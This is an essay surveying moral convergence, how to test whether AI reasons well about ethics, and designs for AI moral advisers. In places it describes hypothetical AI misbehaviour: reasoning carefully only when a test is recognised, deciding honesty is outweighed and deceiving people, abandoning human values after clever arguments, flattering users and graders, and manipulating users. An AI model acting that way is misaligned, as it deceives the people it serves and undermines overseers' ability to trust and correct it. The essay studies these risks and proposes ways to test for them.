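Convergence would be likely if something drew every kind of mind toward the same values, and pleasure might do this. If people directly perceive that a pleasant experience is good while they are having it, then humans, aliens and conscious AIs could all learn that pleasure is good. Forethought's essay describes this idea as having some merit but expresses little confidence in it.

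An antirealist can make a similar case without appealing to moral truths, because part of being in pain is wanting to escape it. MacAskill objects that people value many unpleasant experiences, such as hard exercise and sad films. But people who enjoy sad films still hate severe pain, such as toothache. This shared dislike could support wide agreement about the worst futures, though it would help much less in choosing the best one.

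Some people expect that, after reflection, they would want others to get what those others want. If most people felt this way, their goals would overlap even if their tastes did not. MacAskill compares this expectation to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be their best friend forever, because both people might change beyond recognition. However, the argument only requires general goodwill to survive reflection, and people can feel goodwill towards strangers very unlike themselves.

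Commenting on MacAskill and Moorhouse's post, OscarD argued that richer and more secure people have more time to think about ethics, and that a minority who sincerely sought the truth could gradually influence everyone else. Moorhouse replied that ethics has to compete with other ways to spend free time, and that bad ideas may spread more easily than good ones. OscarD answered that truth-seekers would still move people somewhat in the right direction if an idea's popularity were unrelated to its truth, and that the danger would come if true ideas were systematically less popular.

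This is a strong reply because the random-walk example shows that a modest but lasting pull can have a large effect. But the reply works only if there is a truth for the minority to find, or if its members at least agree enough to all pull the same way.

Some people would reject the premise that the target is narrow. Many futures would satisfy someone who wants a good life for themselves and the people they love, and a future for everyone else that is not terrible. MacAskill recognises this kind of view but doubts that his readers hold it. Many other people probably do, and they could agree on an acceptable future without agreeing on a complete theory of value.

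### The 5 to 10 per cent estimate

MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future will be 5 to 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. He put the figure below 1 per cent in his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, raised it to nearly 10 per cent when he came across some of the arguments about convergence and compromise, then lowered it slightly after studying them more closely.

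The figure is a judgement, not a calculation, and he sets aside the risk of futures containing vast amounts of suffering. Much of his optimism comes from the possibility that only some people will reach the right view but can bargain with the rest. An average of 7 per cent could mean a 7 per cent chance of the best future and a 93 per cent chance of one with almost no value, or it could mean that every likely future is mediocre. Either way, it is far below the 50 per cent that MacAskill requires for a "mostly-great future".

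The estimate affects how to divide effort between reflection and survival. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and futures in which it survives would achieve 10 per cent of their potential on average. Removing every threat to survival would add 2 percentage points to the expected value of the future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 points, or 36 times as much. Nobody could achieve either completely, and MacAskill thinks progress on improving surviving futures is probably harder.

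In Forethought's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn against using doubts about convergence as an excuse to seize power. They distinguish three possibilities: almost nobody converges, humans converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs, or many humans, aliens and AIs all converge. They find the second possibility the least plausible, although it is a popular view. They think shared human preferences are too vague to set all the free parameters, and that anything powerful enough to do so would probably influence non-human minds too.

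The possibility that almost nobody converges is probably a weak reason for an individual to seek power. On the essay's illustrative figures, someone who starts with a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold would gain only about a millionth of the value they could achieve by controlling everything. They could probably do more good by slightly improving humanity's prospects in a world where convergence is possible. The essay therefore recommends acting mostly as if broad convergence is possible, though its authors are not confident that it is.

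Assuming that reflection leads everyone to the same values is sensible when choosing a career, but risky when designing an AI. If this convergence holds for many kinds of minds, an AI that starts with unusual values might still reach good ones through reflection. If only humans converge, the AI's starting values matter a great deal. How much authority a reflective AI should have therefore depends partly on how broad the convergence is.

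### What would count as evidence

Researchers could start to test these predictions long before anyone can simulate a million years of thought.

| Test | Evidence for convergence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Give an AI the same moral arguments in many different orders | It reaches similar conclusions each time | Its conclusions depend heavily on what it read first |
| Give AIs different starting values and let them reflect for longer and longer | The gaps between them shrink or level off | The gaps keep growing |
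| Have people settle their factual disputes and then discuss their values at length | They also come to agree about values | They agree about the facts but not about values |
| Show people the conclusions of a reflection they chose and the reasons for them | Many change what they do | Most ignore conclusions they dislike |
| Follow people's giving as they become much richer | They give away a rising share | The share stays level or falls |

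Agreement between AIs with similar training would be weak evidence that different people's reflection would reach the same values. Researchers would learn most from agreement that appeared only during reflection. Human participants should give their final answers in private, so that researchers don't mistake conformity for convergence. The questions should include subjects such as population ethics, where agreement can't arise merely because the same thing is useful for all the participants' goals.

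Researchers should record agreement about what to avoid separately from agreement about what is best. If thousands of different reflections all led to the conclusion that some future would be terrible, that would be a good reason to rule it out, even if they led to no agreement on what to do instead. If they all led to the same ideal future, researchers should first check whether the models had inherited it from a common source. The best evidence yet that MacAskill and Moorhouse are too pessimistic would be if the models still reached the same ideal after changes to their starting values, the order of the arguments and the training data.

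## Testing whether an AI reasons well about ethics

In 2026, AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures, and mathematicians could trust the proofs because a computer had checked every line. No program can check a moral argument this way. If an AI concluded that settling other galaxies would be wrong, people could confirm that the conclusion followed from its premises, but would still have to decide whether to believe them.

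Philosophical competence is the ability to make real progress on questions that no experiment or formal proof can settle. Anyone who plans to use AI for moral reflection needs to know whether it has this ability, and has to test for it without an answer key.

### Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) argues that a good long-term future depends on answering many philosophical questions that people find very hard. He lists five ways in which this might happen:

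1. People solve the important problems first and program the answers into the AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into the AI.
3. The AI learns to do philosophy from people or from simulations of them.
4. Everyone halts technological progress after AI arrives but before space settlement, and holds a long reflection.
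5. AI systems remain obedient to their users, and enough users care about philosophy to keep a share of the universe safe until they have solved the problems.

Dai thinks it would be hard to complete any of these without something going wrong. The second requires a theory of how philosophy works, which he calls metaphilosophy, and nobody has one. Mathematicians can define a valid proof precisely enough for a computer to check one. Philosophers have made progress too, but they can't state the rule they followed. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai admits that he isn't getting far on the problem alone and asks why almost nobody else is interested in it.

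The same ignorance makes the third option risky. Developers can train an AI on the writings of great philosophers, but they don't know which habits of thought produced the progress, so they can't easily tell whether the AI has learned those habits or only the writing style.

One commenter on Dai's post suspected that his list showed a lack of imagination. The commenter pointed out that physicists made quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, the most precise theory in science, although its mathematics is still inconsistent. People can evidently use a method successfully before they understand why it works. But physicists could check their results with experiments, which philosophers lack. Another commenter asked whether a fairly good future requires so much philosophy. Dai agreed that people might get lucky, but he would rather not depend on it.

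Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had more hope for the fifth option, because careful users could ask an obedient AI to help them with philosophy. Dai answered that an AI in a fast-moving world might have to ask its users about many things, and that the questions could corrupt their values. He also expected companies to neglect philosophical ability if customers would pay more for technical ability. Shah thought AI might narrow the gap between philosophical and technical ability. He reasoned that humans are only just capable of philosophy, so there may be more room for improvement in it, but he called this intuition fragile and probably wrong.

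If an AI were obviously bad at moral philosophy, people would probably notice and be reluctant to trust it, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The greater danger is an AI that persuades much better than it reasons, because its arguments would impress the people who were supposed to notice the problem.

### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith describes a more limited task. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He sees much of philosophy as extending concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. For example, philosophers have often defined knowledge as justified true belief. But suppose someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and seems justified, yet few people would call it knowledge. A philosopher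 then has to revise either the definition or the intuition, and may go back and forth until the two fit.

AI developers face a similar problem, which they call out-of-distribution generalisation. They train a model on some situations and need it to behave well in others. An AI that has learned to be honest in ordinary conversation will meet cases no human has faced and will have to work out what honesty requires there.

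Carlsmith divides the challenge into capability and disposition. An AI has the capability if it can do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it actually does so. A lawyer, for example, may know what a fair judge would say and still argue for the client. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to acquire the capability, so he worries more about the disposition. This makes testing difficult because tests mostly measure capability. A model might reason carefully when it recognises a test, but carelessly or in pursuit of some other goal in actual use.

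He says "human-like" instead of "correct" because some ethical questions may have no correct answer. Suppose an AI has to decide whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. People could extend their existing moral practices to this case in several ways. Perhaps none is objectively right, but people may still want the AI to choose the one they would choose. Teaching an AI to do this would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it physics. Different people would extend the same practices differently, so developers would have to decide whose philosophy to teach.

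A moral realist might want a different test. If there are moral truths, human ways of reasoning could be bad at finding them, and an AI that reasoned in an unfamiliar way might do better. Testers should therefore say whether they are measuring how well an AI predicts what thoughtful people would eventually conclude or how well it finds moral truths. An AI that does the first passes Carlsmith's test, but a realist would also want some reason to think those people would be right.

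Carlsmith thinks most philosophical mistakes are recoverable. People make them constantly, on questions from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person, and society keeps functioning. No one needs subtle philosophy, either, to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or escape its developers' control. A philosophical error threatens humanity's whole future only if it sends people permanently down the wrong path.

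Manipulation could be an error of that kind, because no agreed rule separates it from persuasion. Advanced AI may become far better at predicting people's reactions than parents are at predicting their children's, so it would constantly face borderline cases. It often couldn't ask people for guidance, because they might not understand the case or there might be no time. Asking could itself be manipulative, since an AI that knows one wording will get a yes and another a no determines the answer by how it phrases the question.

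People might never correct such a mistake, since successful manipulation could leave them satisfied with the result. Carlsmith would postpone many other difficult questions, such as how to settle space, until safe AI systems can help with them. He doubts that the question of manipulation can wait, because those systems would already be able to manipulate the people they were helping.

### Benchmarks that grade the reasoning

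Most early tests of AI ethics checked only the verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticize existing evaluations for focusing on whether models match human judgements. A model could do well on such a test by predicting what people usually say. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare such a model to a program that nobody would call good at arithmetic, because it perfectly predicts people's answers to arithmetic questions, including the wrong ones.

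*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) grades language models' moral reasoning to test whether they could serve as artificial moral assistants, which help people deliberate without deciding for them. In its benchmark, the model first turns an abstract value into a rule for a particular situation, then judges whether an action obeys the rule. In one example, a terminally ill patient asks a doctor for help to die. The model starts with the value of sanctity, derives the rule that the doctor should uphold the sanctity of life, and concludes that helping the patient would break it.

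Of the 18 open models tested, the best, Qwen 2.5 32B, scored 62 out of 100 overall. When it produced its own reasoning, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time at applying rules but only 70 per cent at deriving them. Deriving rules is the more important step for unfamiliar questions, where people may agree that fairness matters but not know what it requires.

Another part of the benchmark is closely related to Dai's worry about persuasive arguments. For each judgement, the researchers generated one argument that the action obeyed the rule and one that the action broke it, so the collection included bad arguments that sounded plausible. The best model agreed with human judges about which arguments were correct 71 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. However, Galatolo and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering,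 and newer models would probably do better. The 97 per cent figure also comes from an automatic grader that, when tested, agreed with human judges on only three-quarters of the arguments.

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) relies much more on human experts. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 dilemmas. Some dilemmas are everyday ones, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI acting on its own must decide, for example, whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The experts weighted each criterion from -3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point.

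The researchers applied these criteria to the intermediate reasoning of 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On average, the models met 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48 per cent of those for weighing considerations against one another logically. When told to use a particular moral theory, they scored about 65 per cent on both Kantian ethics and utilitarianism, 58 per cent on virtue ethics, and 57 per cent on a version of contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. In a simulated ethics committee, such differences could give some theories better advocates than others.

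*MoReBench* also had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, to check that its criteria didn't favour one side. Any test of contested questions should include this safeguard. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that could easily be chance. The test therefore seems to reward good reasoning whichever conclusion it supports. But even the experts' arguments, at about 500 words each, fell well short of a perfect score, which suggests that the marking made the test harder.

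Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, examined how the models' answers had been marked. The experts had written checklists while the models had written open-ended answers, so Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too. Claude Opus 4.6's checklists covered 89 per cent of the experts' points, whereas its open-ended answers to the same cases had scored 71 per cent. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. They had these criteria rewritten and marked the original answers again.

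| Model | Original score | Score after the rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |
| Average of 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |

This is good evidence that the original marking made the models look worse than they were, but weaker evidence that they reason well. GPT-5.4 proposed the new criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, so AI systems helped write the criteria used to judge AI systems. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, did almost as well as GPT-5.4 and beat Claude Sonnet 4. This may be because analysing a tidy dilemma is easy, or because the new criteria are too general to separate good answers from mediocre ones.

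Zhu and Lazar also looked for moral points that appeared only in the experts' checklists or only in the models'. The models had more than twice as many. Many of the models' extra points concerned how to think about the case, such as separating facts from assumptions. The experts and the models were about even on consequences and harm. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't establish whether a model's final recommendation follows from its reasons, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants moral conclusions and not just lists of relevant points.

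### Ratings, distractions and wording

Researchers can also ask people to judge AI moral advice. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Such ratings measure whether the advice sounds wise, and a skilled flatterer could do as well on them as a skilled philosopher. They also weaken the reply that people would notice bad philosophy, because they suggest that people may credit an AI with expertise before anyone has established that it has any.

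Kilov and colleagues asked for more specific judgements. They gave 12 published dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to 22 members of the public. They kept the best human answer to each dilemma, then had 590 raters compare answers in pairs. The raters said which answer was better at five tasks:

- spotting the morally important features
- judging how much each one mattered
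- giving reasons
- reaching a clear conclusion
- noticing what further information would help

No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task. GPT-4o had its largest advantage, which was also the largest of any model, at spotting important features. The statistical model implies that it would beat a human answer on this task about 58 per cent of the time. This is a modest lead over laypeople, and the published dilemmas may have been in the models' training data.

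The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios and buried the important facts among irrelevant details. This time, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the important facts. Published dilemmas are easier because the writer has already removed nearly all the morally irrelevant details. Real requests for advice are messier. Someone might mention a sister's visit, a broken car and an unpaid debt, and only the debt might matter.

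Lazar is an author of both this study and the more optimistic one with Zhu. The two are compatible, since models may be good at analysing the considerations in a neat case but bad at finding them in a messy one.

Other studies have found that models' moral judgements change in response to things that should make no difference. Zhu and Lazar report that Shaw and colleagues (2026) shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent by adding incidental emotional context, even in cases with little ambiguity. Zhu and Lazar also cite Cheung and colleagues (2025), who found stronger cognitive biases in models' moral decisions than in people's. Kilov and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Albrecht and colleagues reversed models' verdicts with simple wording changes that kept the moral content the same.

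A high correlation with human judgements can hide large disagreements, as Grizzard and colleagues point out in a 2025 study of ChatGPT. Suppose people rate the wrongness of three acts as 1, 2 and 3 out of 10, and a model rates them as 6, 7 and 8. The correlation is perfect, but the model rates acts that people consider trivial as seriously wrong.

### From familiar questions to unfamiliar ones

All these tests compare a model's answers with views people already hold. In the long reflection, people will need help with questions they have not answered, but a model would usually get no credit on these tests for noticing a moral consideration everyone else had missed. Good scores show that a model knows the existing considerations and can arrange them sensibly, which is necessary for good philosophy but probably not enough.

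In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call one part of this difficulty the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. The imitation could work perfectly on familiar cases and fail on new ones. They recommend adversarial tests, which try to make the model fail, as well as tests that look for positive evidence of competence. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, gives the example of an AI that allocates organs for transplant. It would need to reason reliably about combinations of facts that no tester had foreseen.

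Benchmarks also differ in what they measure. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* attributes many of the conflicting results to different definitions of moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, treats the recorded failures as evidence against robust moral competence, even though the models' answers can sometimes seem appropriate or persuasive. That conclusion is reasonable for the models in these studies, but developers release new ones every few months, so the results soon become outdated.

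Some proposals would let testers go beyond existing human opinion. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, suggests that human philosophers could train an AI to be slightly better at philosophy than they are, because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. That AI would then grade the next, and so on. The graders would mark the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion.

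Errors could accumulate over generations. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of choosing a successor that reasoned better, rather than one that was merely more persuasive, the chance of ten correct choices in a row would be about 60 per cent. On Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse also doubts that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. Human philosophers could keep checking a sample of each generation's work, but that would help less and less as the arguments went beyond their understanding.

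Another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to build several AIs with different rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simple theories. Testers would find out which AI was most accurate in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask it the philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising approach, but admits that reasoning that works well in science may not work well in ethics, where the right answer could depend on starting with the right intuitions.

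*MoReBench* provides a little evidence against the plan. Models' scores on it had almost no relationship to their scores in mathematics, coding or general reasoning (correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22). The comparison covered only 14 models and there are doubts about the marking, so this is far from decisive. But it suggests that testers should check for a connection between scientific and moral reasoning before relying on one.

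### Arguments that could make an AI abandon human values

Evolutionary debunking arguments cast doubt on values that natural selection would have favoured whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad consider these arguments some of the best empirically motivated reasons to change one's values. They argue that debunking makes the alignment problem harder to define, limits which solutions are acceptable and makes those solutions harder to carry out.

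This makes debunking arguments a useful test. Some human attitudes, such as indifference to distant strangers, may well deserve less trust once their origin is clear, so an AI that never let these arguments affect any of its moral views might be repeating what it had learned. But an AI that found them convincing might discard human values altogether, including the ones that made it safe.

In a good answer, the AI would recognise that the evolutionary argument against our moral beliefs mainly threatens moral realists, and that it casts doubt on more than the person making it may intend. If natural selection discredits loyalty to one's family, it may also discredit the belief that pain is bad, which someone might have hoped to rely on instead. The AI should also apply this reasoning to its own values, which came from a training process that rewarded answers people liked. That process is no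 better a guarantee of truth than evolution.

In a serious reply to the argument, Bentham's Bulldog points out that natural selection didn't aim at philosophical knowledge, yet gave people a general ability to reason that they can use to discover philosophical truths. Some moral beliefs might come from that ability rather than from selection for the beliefs themselves. The testers need not insist that this reply succeeds, but an AI that never considers it hasn't examined the argument properly.

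Testers should measure how much an argument changes the AI's views and behaviour, as well as what the AI says about it. Suppose an argument has four independent premises and the AI is 80 per cent confident of each. The chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent, so the AI should take the conclusion seriously without acting as if it were established. A model that began to treat human wishes as unimportant after one clever conversation would fail the test, however good its analysis was.

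Carlsmith mentions a similar danger, in which an AI starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that honesty is misguided or outweighed, and begins to deceive people. Dai has recently become less hopeful that an AI can be both well aligned and very good at philosophy. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, he observes that philosophers have not settled what values are, so the right attitude for now is confusion or uncertainty. An AI that shared this uncertainty might reasonably wonder whether human values deserved its loyalty. Testers should therefore check that an AI can doubt the foundations of its rules and still obey them.

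Failing every AI that reaches a strange conclusion would be a mistake. The same Forethought podcast discusses how selecting against answers that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. Testers can allow an AI to argue for almost anything, as long as it explains the argument openly and doesn't act on it by itself.

### A practical test plan

Researchers could start testing existing models now, with a panel of philosophers who disagree with one another. The panel should set the questions and pass marks before seeing any results, and keep the questions secret so they don't end up in training data.

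1. **Rediscovery.** Train a model only on text written before 1963, when Edmund Gettier published his famous objection to defining knowledge as justified true belief. See whether the model can find the objection when asked to criticise the definition. Philosophers soon accepted that Gettier had found a real problem, so this comes as close to an answer key as philosophy allows. Testers could repeat the exercise with other breakthroughs, though even a perfect record would say more about finding arguments than about choosing the right values.
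2. **Planted flaws.** Give the model philosophical arguments in which experts have hidden mistakes, and have skilled writers make some of the flawed arguments more attractive than the sound ones. This directly tests whether it can tell a good argument from a persuasive one.
3. **Messy new cases.** Hide the morally important facts among irrelevant ones, as Kilov and colleagues did, and include cases about digital minds or space settlement that have few human precedents. Carlsmith would particularly want examples of philosophy in practice, where someone has to apply a principle on the spot, because academic papers rarely show this.
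4. **Long reflection in a closed setting.** Let the model reconsider its principles over many sessions, with debunking arguments among its reading, and perhaps let it modify itself. Carlsmith suggests experiments of this kind, provided that the system is safely contained. Testers should compare its values before and after, and have philosophers judge the reason for each change.
5. **Behaviour at work.** Give the model ordinary tasks that raise the same moral questions without announcing a test. If it condemns manipulation in an essay and then manipulates a customer to make a sale, it has the capability without the disposition. Tools that reveal a model's internal reasoning could help to show why.

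Human philosophers should take the second and third tests too. Otherwise nobody will know whether a score of 60 per cent is poor or as good as people can manage.

Three signs of failure deserve special attention, because each can look like success.

One problem to test for is flattery. Testers could show a model the same proposal many times, telling it that the user supports the proposal in half the trials and opposes it in the other half. If the model endorses the proposal in 70 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, the 30-point gap measures how much it is telling users what they want to hear. The model may reasonably adjust its tone or examples to suit the user, but its verdict should stay the same. Models can also learn to flatter the people who grade them during training, so some of the graders used in testing should hold different moral views. For example, if the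 training graders were utilitarians, some of the test graders should be Kantians.

Agreement between models can also mislead if it comes only from shared training data. Testers can estimate how often models make the same mistakes by asking them questions with known answers. If two models each get 20 per cent of these questions wrong and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 4 per cent. If both are wrong on 15 per cent, they share many of their mistakes, and their agreement about ethics deserves much less weight.

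Finally, a model's verdicts may shift with the wording of the question. Testers should rephrase each question in many ways, change the order of the options and add irrelevant emotional details. They should also check with human readers that the moral content has stayed the same, since a small change of wording can sometimes make a moral difference. Occasional reversals are acceptable on questions where the arguments are evenly balanced, and are reasonable for a model that reports 50 per cent confidence. It is more worrying if a model reaches opposite conclusions with great confidence each time, because its confidence then does not indicate whether it is right. People should not use such a model's verdict to justify any step that they could not undo.

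## Bringing AI advice and mediation to people

Even if an AI reasons well about ethics, people have to decide how to use it. They could ask for its verdict, have it question them until they reach their own, or have it look for common ground among them. In each case people do the reflecting, so the AI's effect on their thinking matters as much as how well it reasons.

### Two kinds of personal adviser

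People often fall short of their own moral standards because they lack time or information. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know which materials it contains or where the rubbish in each bin ends up. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that would gather this information. Users would state their principles, or answer questions about particular situations so that the software could infer them. It would then rank the available options by how well they fit those principles.

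The adviser is modeled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all non-moral facts, can consider them all at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same answer, but the adviser's answers depend on the user's principles, so a utilitarian and a Catholic could ask the same question and get opposite advice.

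Experts would build limits into the adviser, such as a refusal to advise on killing or stealing, to keep it from helping psychopaths. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that these limits would occasionally rule out the right act. The limits could also preserve a society's moral errors. Some American states before the Civil War treated helping a slave escape as theft, so an adviser with a rule against stealing might have refused to help.

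Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, prefers an assistant that questions the user instead of recommending anything. He developed the idea with Jan Deckers and named it SocrAI, after Socrates. The user gives a provisional answer, and the assistant asks what evidence supports it, what its terms mean and whether the conclusion follows. It can also describe what the main ethical theories imply, help the user imagine how other people think and feel, and warn the user when their physical state may be affecting their judgement.

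A woman might be deciding whether to move her elderly father into a care home. If she told Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser that she valued her father's independence above his safety, it might compare local services and recommend care at home. Lara's assistant would first ask the woman for her own view. It might then ask what she means by independence, whether her father has said what he wants, and whether she would give the same answer about a friend's father.

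The first design is better for someone who knows what they value and needs help acting on it. It is much less suitable for a long reflection, which is meant to test whether people's values are mistaken. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* objects that such advisers overlook how often people's values change, and that people may be unable to say what they value.

Giubilini and Savulescu reply that surprising advice would make users think again. A utilitarian whose adviser recommended giving half their income to charity might settle on giving a third, or might decide that utilitarianism asks too much. Either response could be real moral reflection or an excuse to keep the money, and the adviser could not tell which.

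The Socratic design is more promising for reflection, though it is less neutral than Lara hopes. *AI Moral Enhancement* points out that checking whether a judgement is ethically plausible already brings in some moral content. The choice of questions matters too, because asking a meat-eater about the pain of pigs leads in a different direction from asking about the livelihoods of farmers, even though both questions are fair.

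Lara also concludes that only people who already value an examined life would willingly take part in the questioning, since many of the people Socrates questioned became tense and hostile. The people who most need the assistant would therefore benefit least from it, and a company selling one would be under pressure to make it more agreeable.

### Accepting a verdict without the reasons

Moral deference means accepting a moral verdict because another person or system gives it, without grasping the reasons. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) contrast it with what they call inspiration, where an adviser helps people understand the reasons themselves. They want moral advisers to inspire in this sense. For example, Sonja has to trust Rahij if he only tells her that it is raining, but she can see the rain herself if he points at the window.

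Philosophers have made several arguments against deferring to others on moral questions. Alison Hills holds that moral understanding, unlike a memorised verdict, helps people with new cases. For example, someone who knows that stealing from a friend is wrong, but not why, may not know whether it is wrong to publish a song the friend wrote. Virtue ethicists add that people develop good character only by practising moral judgement. Fileva argues that everyone has a duty to contribute to their community's moral thinking, so those who always defer are free-riding on everyone else.

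An obvious reply is that people defer to others all the time. Hardly anyone, for example, can check for themselves why the sky is blue. If an adviser makes fewer moral mistakes than its users, users who insist on thinking for themselves will harm other people more often than those who defer to it. If a doctor wrongly refuses a patient a ventilator, it doesn't help the patient that the doctor reasoned independently.

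This reply is strong in an emergency but much weaker for a whole civilisation with time to think. If 101 people are each right about a moral question 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all defer to an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time, each person becomes more reliable, but the majority's accuracy falls to 90 per cent.

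People's errors are rarely independent. Nearly everyone in a slave-owning society may share the same prejudice, and a good AI adviser would then judge better than the majority. But a society can discover that its adviser is wrong only if some people still work out their own answers. That is a good reason to treat the adviser as one participant in the debate, even if it is the best one.

### Losing moral skill through disuse

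The philosopher Shannon Vallor warns of moral deskilling, in which people who leave moral decisions to machines gradually become worse at making them. Landes and colleagues compare this to the effect of satellite navigation, citing a study by Dahmani and Bohbot that linked heavy use to a poorer sense of direction.

One reply is that people who lose one skill often gain a more useful one, and few drivers now need to read a paper map. Vallor answers that moral skill is valuable in itself, because people who could not be just or compassionate without a machine would be diminished. Even people who reject this view need moral judgement to supervise the AI, and if they lose it they may not notice when the advice goes wrong.

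AI can also teach. Landes and colleagues mention research in which professional players of the board game Go improved after studying how AI systems played. This is encouraging, but the Go players kept playing their own games and could see who won, while someone who follows moral advice often gets no such result to learn from.

Both sides argue mostly from analogy, and a trial could help settle the matter. Researchers could ask people to judge unfamiliar cases with and without an AI adviser, then test them again after they have used it for a year. At first, they might give well-reasoned answers in 50 per cent of cases alone and 80 per cent with help. If after a year they still score 80 per cent with help but only 40 per cent alone, they have lost skill, even though every session with the adviser looked like a success. If they instead score 60 per cent alone, they have learned something. Designers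 could make learning more likely by having users commit to an answer before they see the AI's, and by leaving some decisions entirely to users.

### How a well-meaning AI could corrupt its users

Wei Dai worries that an AI's questions could corrupt its users' values. This could happen even if no one, including the AI, intends any harm. Suppose a company trains a Socratic assistant to ask the questions that users rate as most helpful. If people rate questions higher when they make them feel wise, the assistant will learn to ask more questions of that kind.

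Lara describes a similar risk, hypernudging, in which software learns from a person's past behaviour and keeps adjusting how it presents their options. He raises this as an objection to rival designs, but his own may have the same problem. He suggests that his assistant might learn that it is better to follow a user's argument to its end than to correct an inaccuracy at once, which good teachers sometimes do but skilled manipulators do too. Giubilini and Savulescu go further and say that their adviser might ideally become a persuader.

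Some evidence supports Dai's worry. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, cite recent research suggesting that repeated conversations with an AI can shape people's values through the AI's framing and vocabulary without their noticing. They also discuss several experiments in which researchers used chatbots to move people towards the middle of a scale on divisive political topics and counted this movement as success.

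Such experiments measure whether people change their views, but not whether their new views are better. A person who moves from 7 to 4 on a question about immigration may have reconsidered the issue, but may also have been tired or deferred to an AI that sounded confident. A more moderate view isn't always better, either. In the debate over slavery, it would have been morally wrong to take a position midway between abolitionists and slaveholders.

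The range of opinion across a whole society could also narrow. Language models have political and moral biases, so the opposing views they generate may seem diverse but come from a small range of moral outlooks. If billions of people consulted the same few models, they might all hear the same objections, even if each conversation seemed balanced.

People may also trust an AI's moral decisions for poor reasons. Yang's *Reverence over Rapidness* reports twelve experiments with 6,971 participants, who appreciated an AI more when it took longer over a moral trade-off than over a non-moral one with the same structure. The experiments included classic dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, and ordinary decisions about dividing resources. The preference persisted when the delay made the outcome worse, but disappeared when the decision was not moral or involved no trade-off. Yang argues that people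 expect a good moral decision-maker to hesitate, and apply this expectation to machines without asking whether the extra time improves the decision.

If AI compresses centuries of moral thought into months, the public might reject a sound conclusion because it came too quickly. A developer could also win undeserved trust by adding a pause before the AI answers. A delay would be more useful if people spent it working out their own answer.

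### Practising disagreement

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues at Oxford designed a tool to address radical moral disagreements without trying to bring people together. In these disagreements, such as those over abortion, war and immigration, people's positions form part of their identity and there may be no principled middle ground. Many people avoid discussing these subjects because they fear the social consequences.

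The prototype, called CONSIDER, first helps users to state their view, their reasons and how strongly they hold it. A separate AI agent uses a summary of this to write a profile of a realistic opponent, and another argues from that profile. Fixing the opponent's values in advance should make it harder for the AI to drift towards what the user wants to hear. During the conversation, the AI also tries to identify whether the two sides differ over facts or values. Afterwards, the software shows where they agreed and disagreed, and how strongly moral concerns such as harm or fairness featured.

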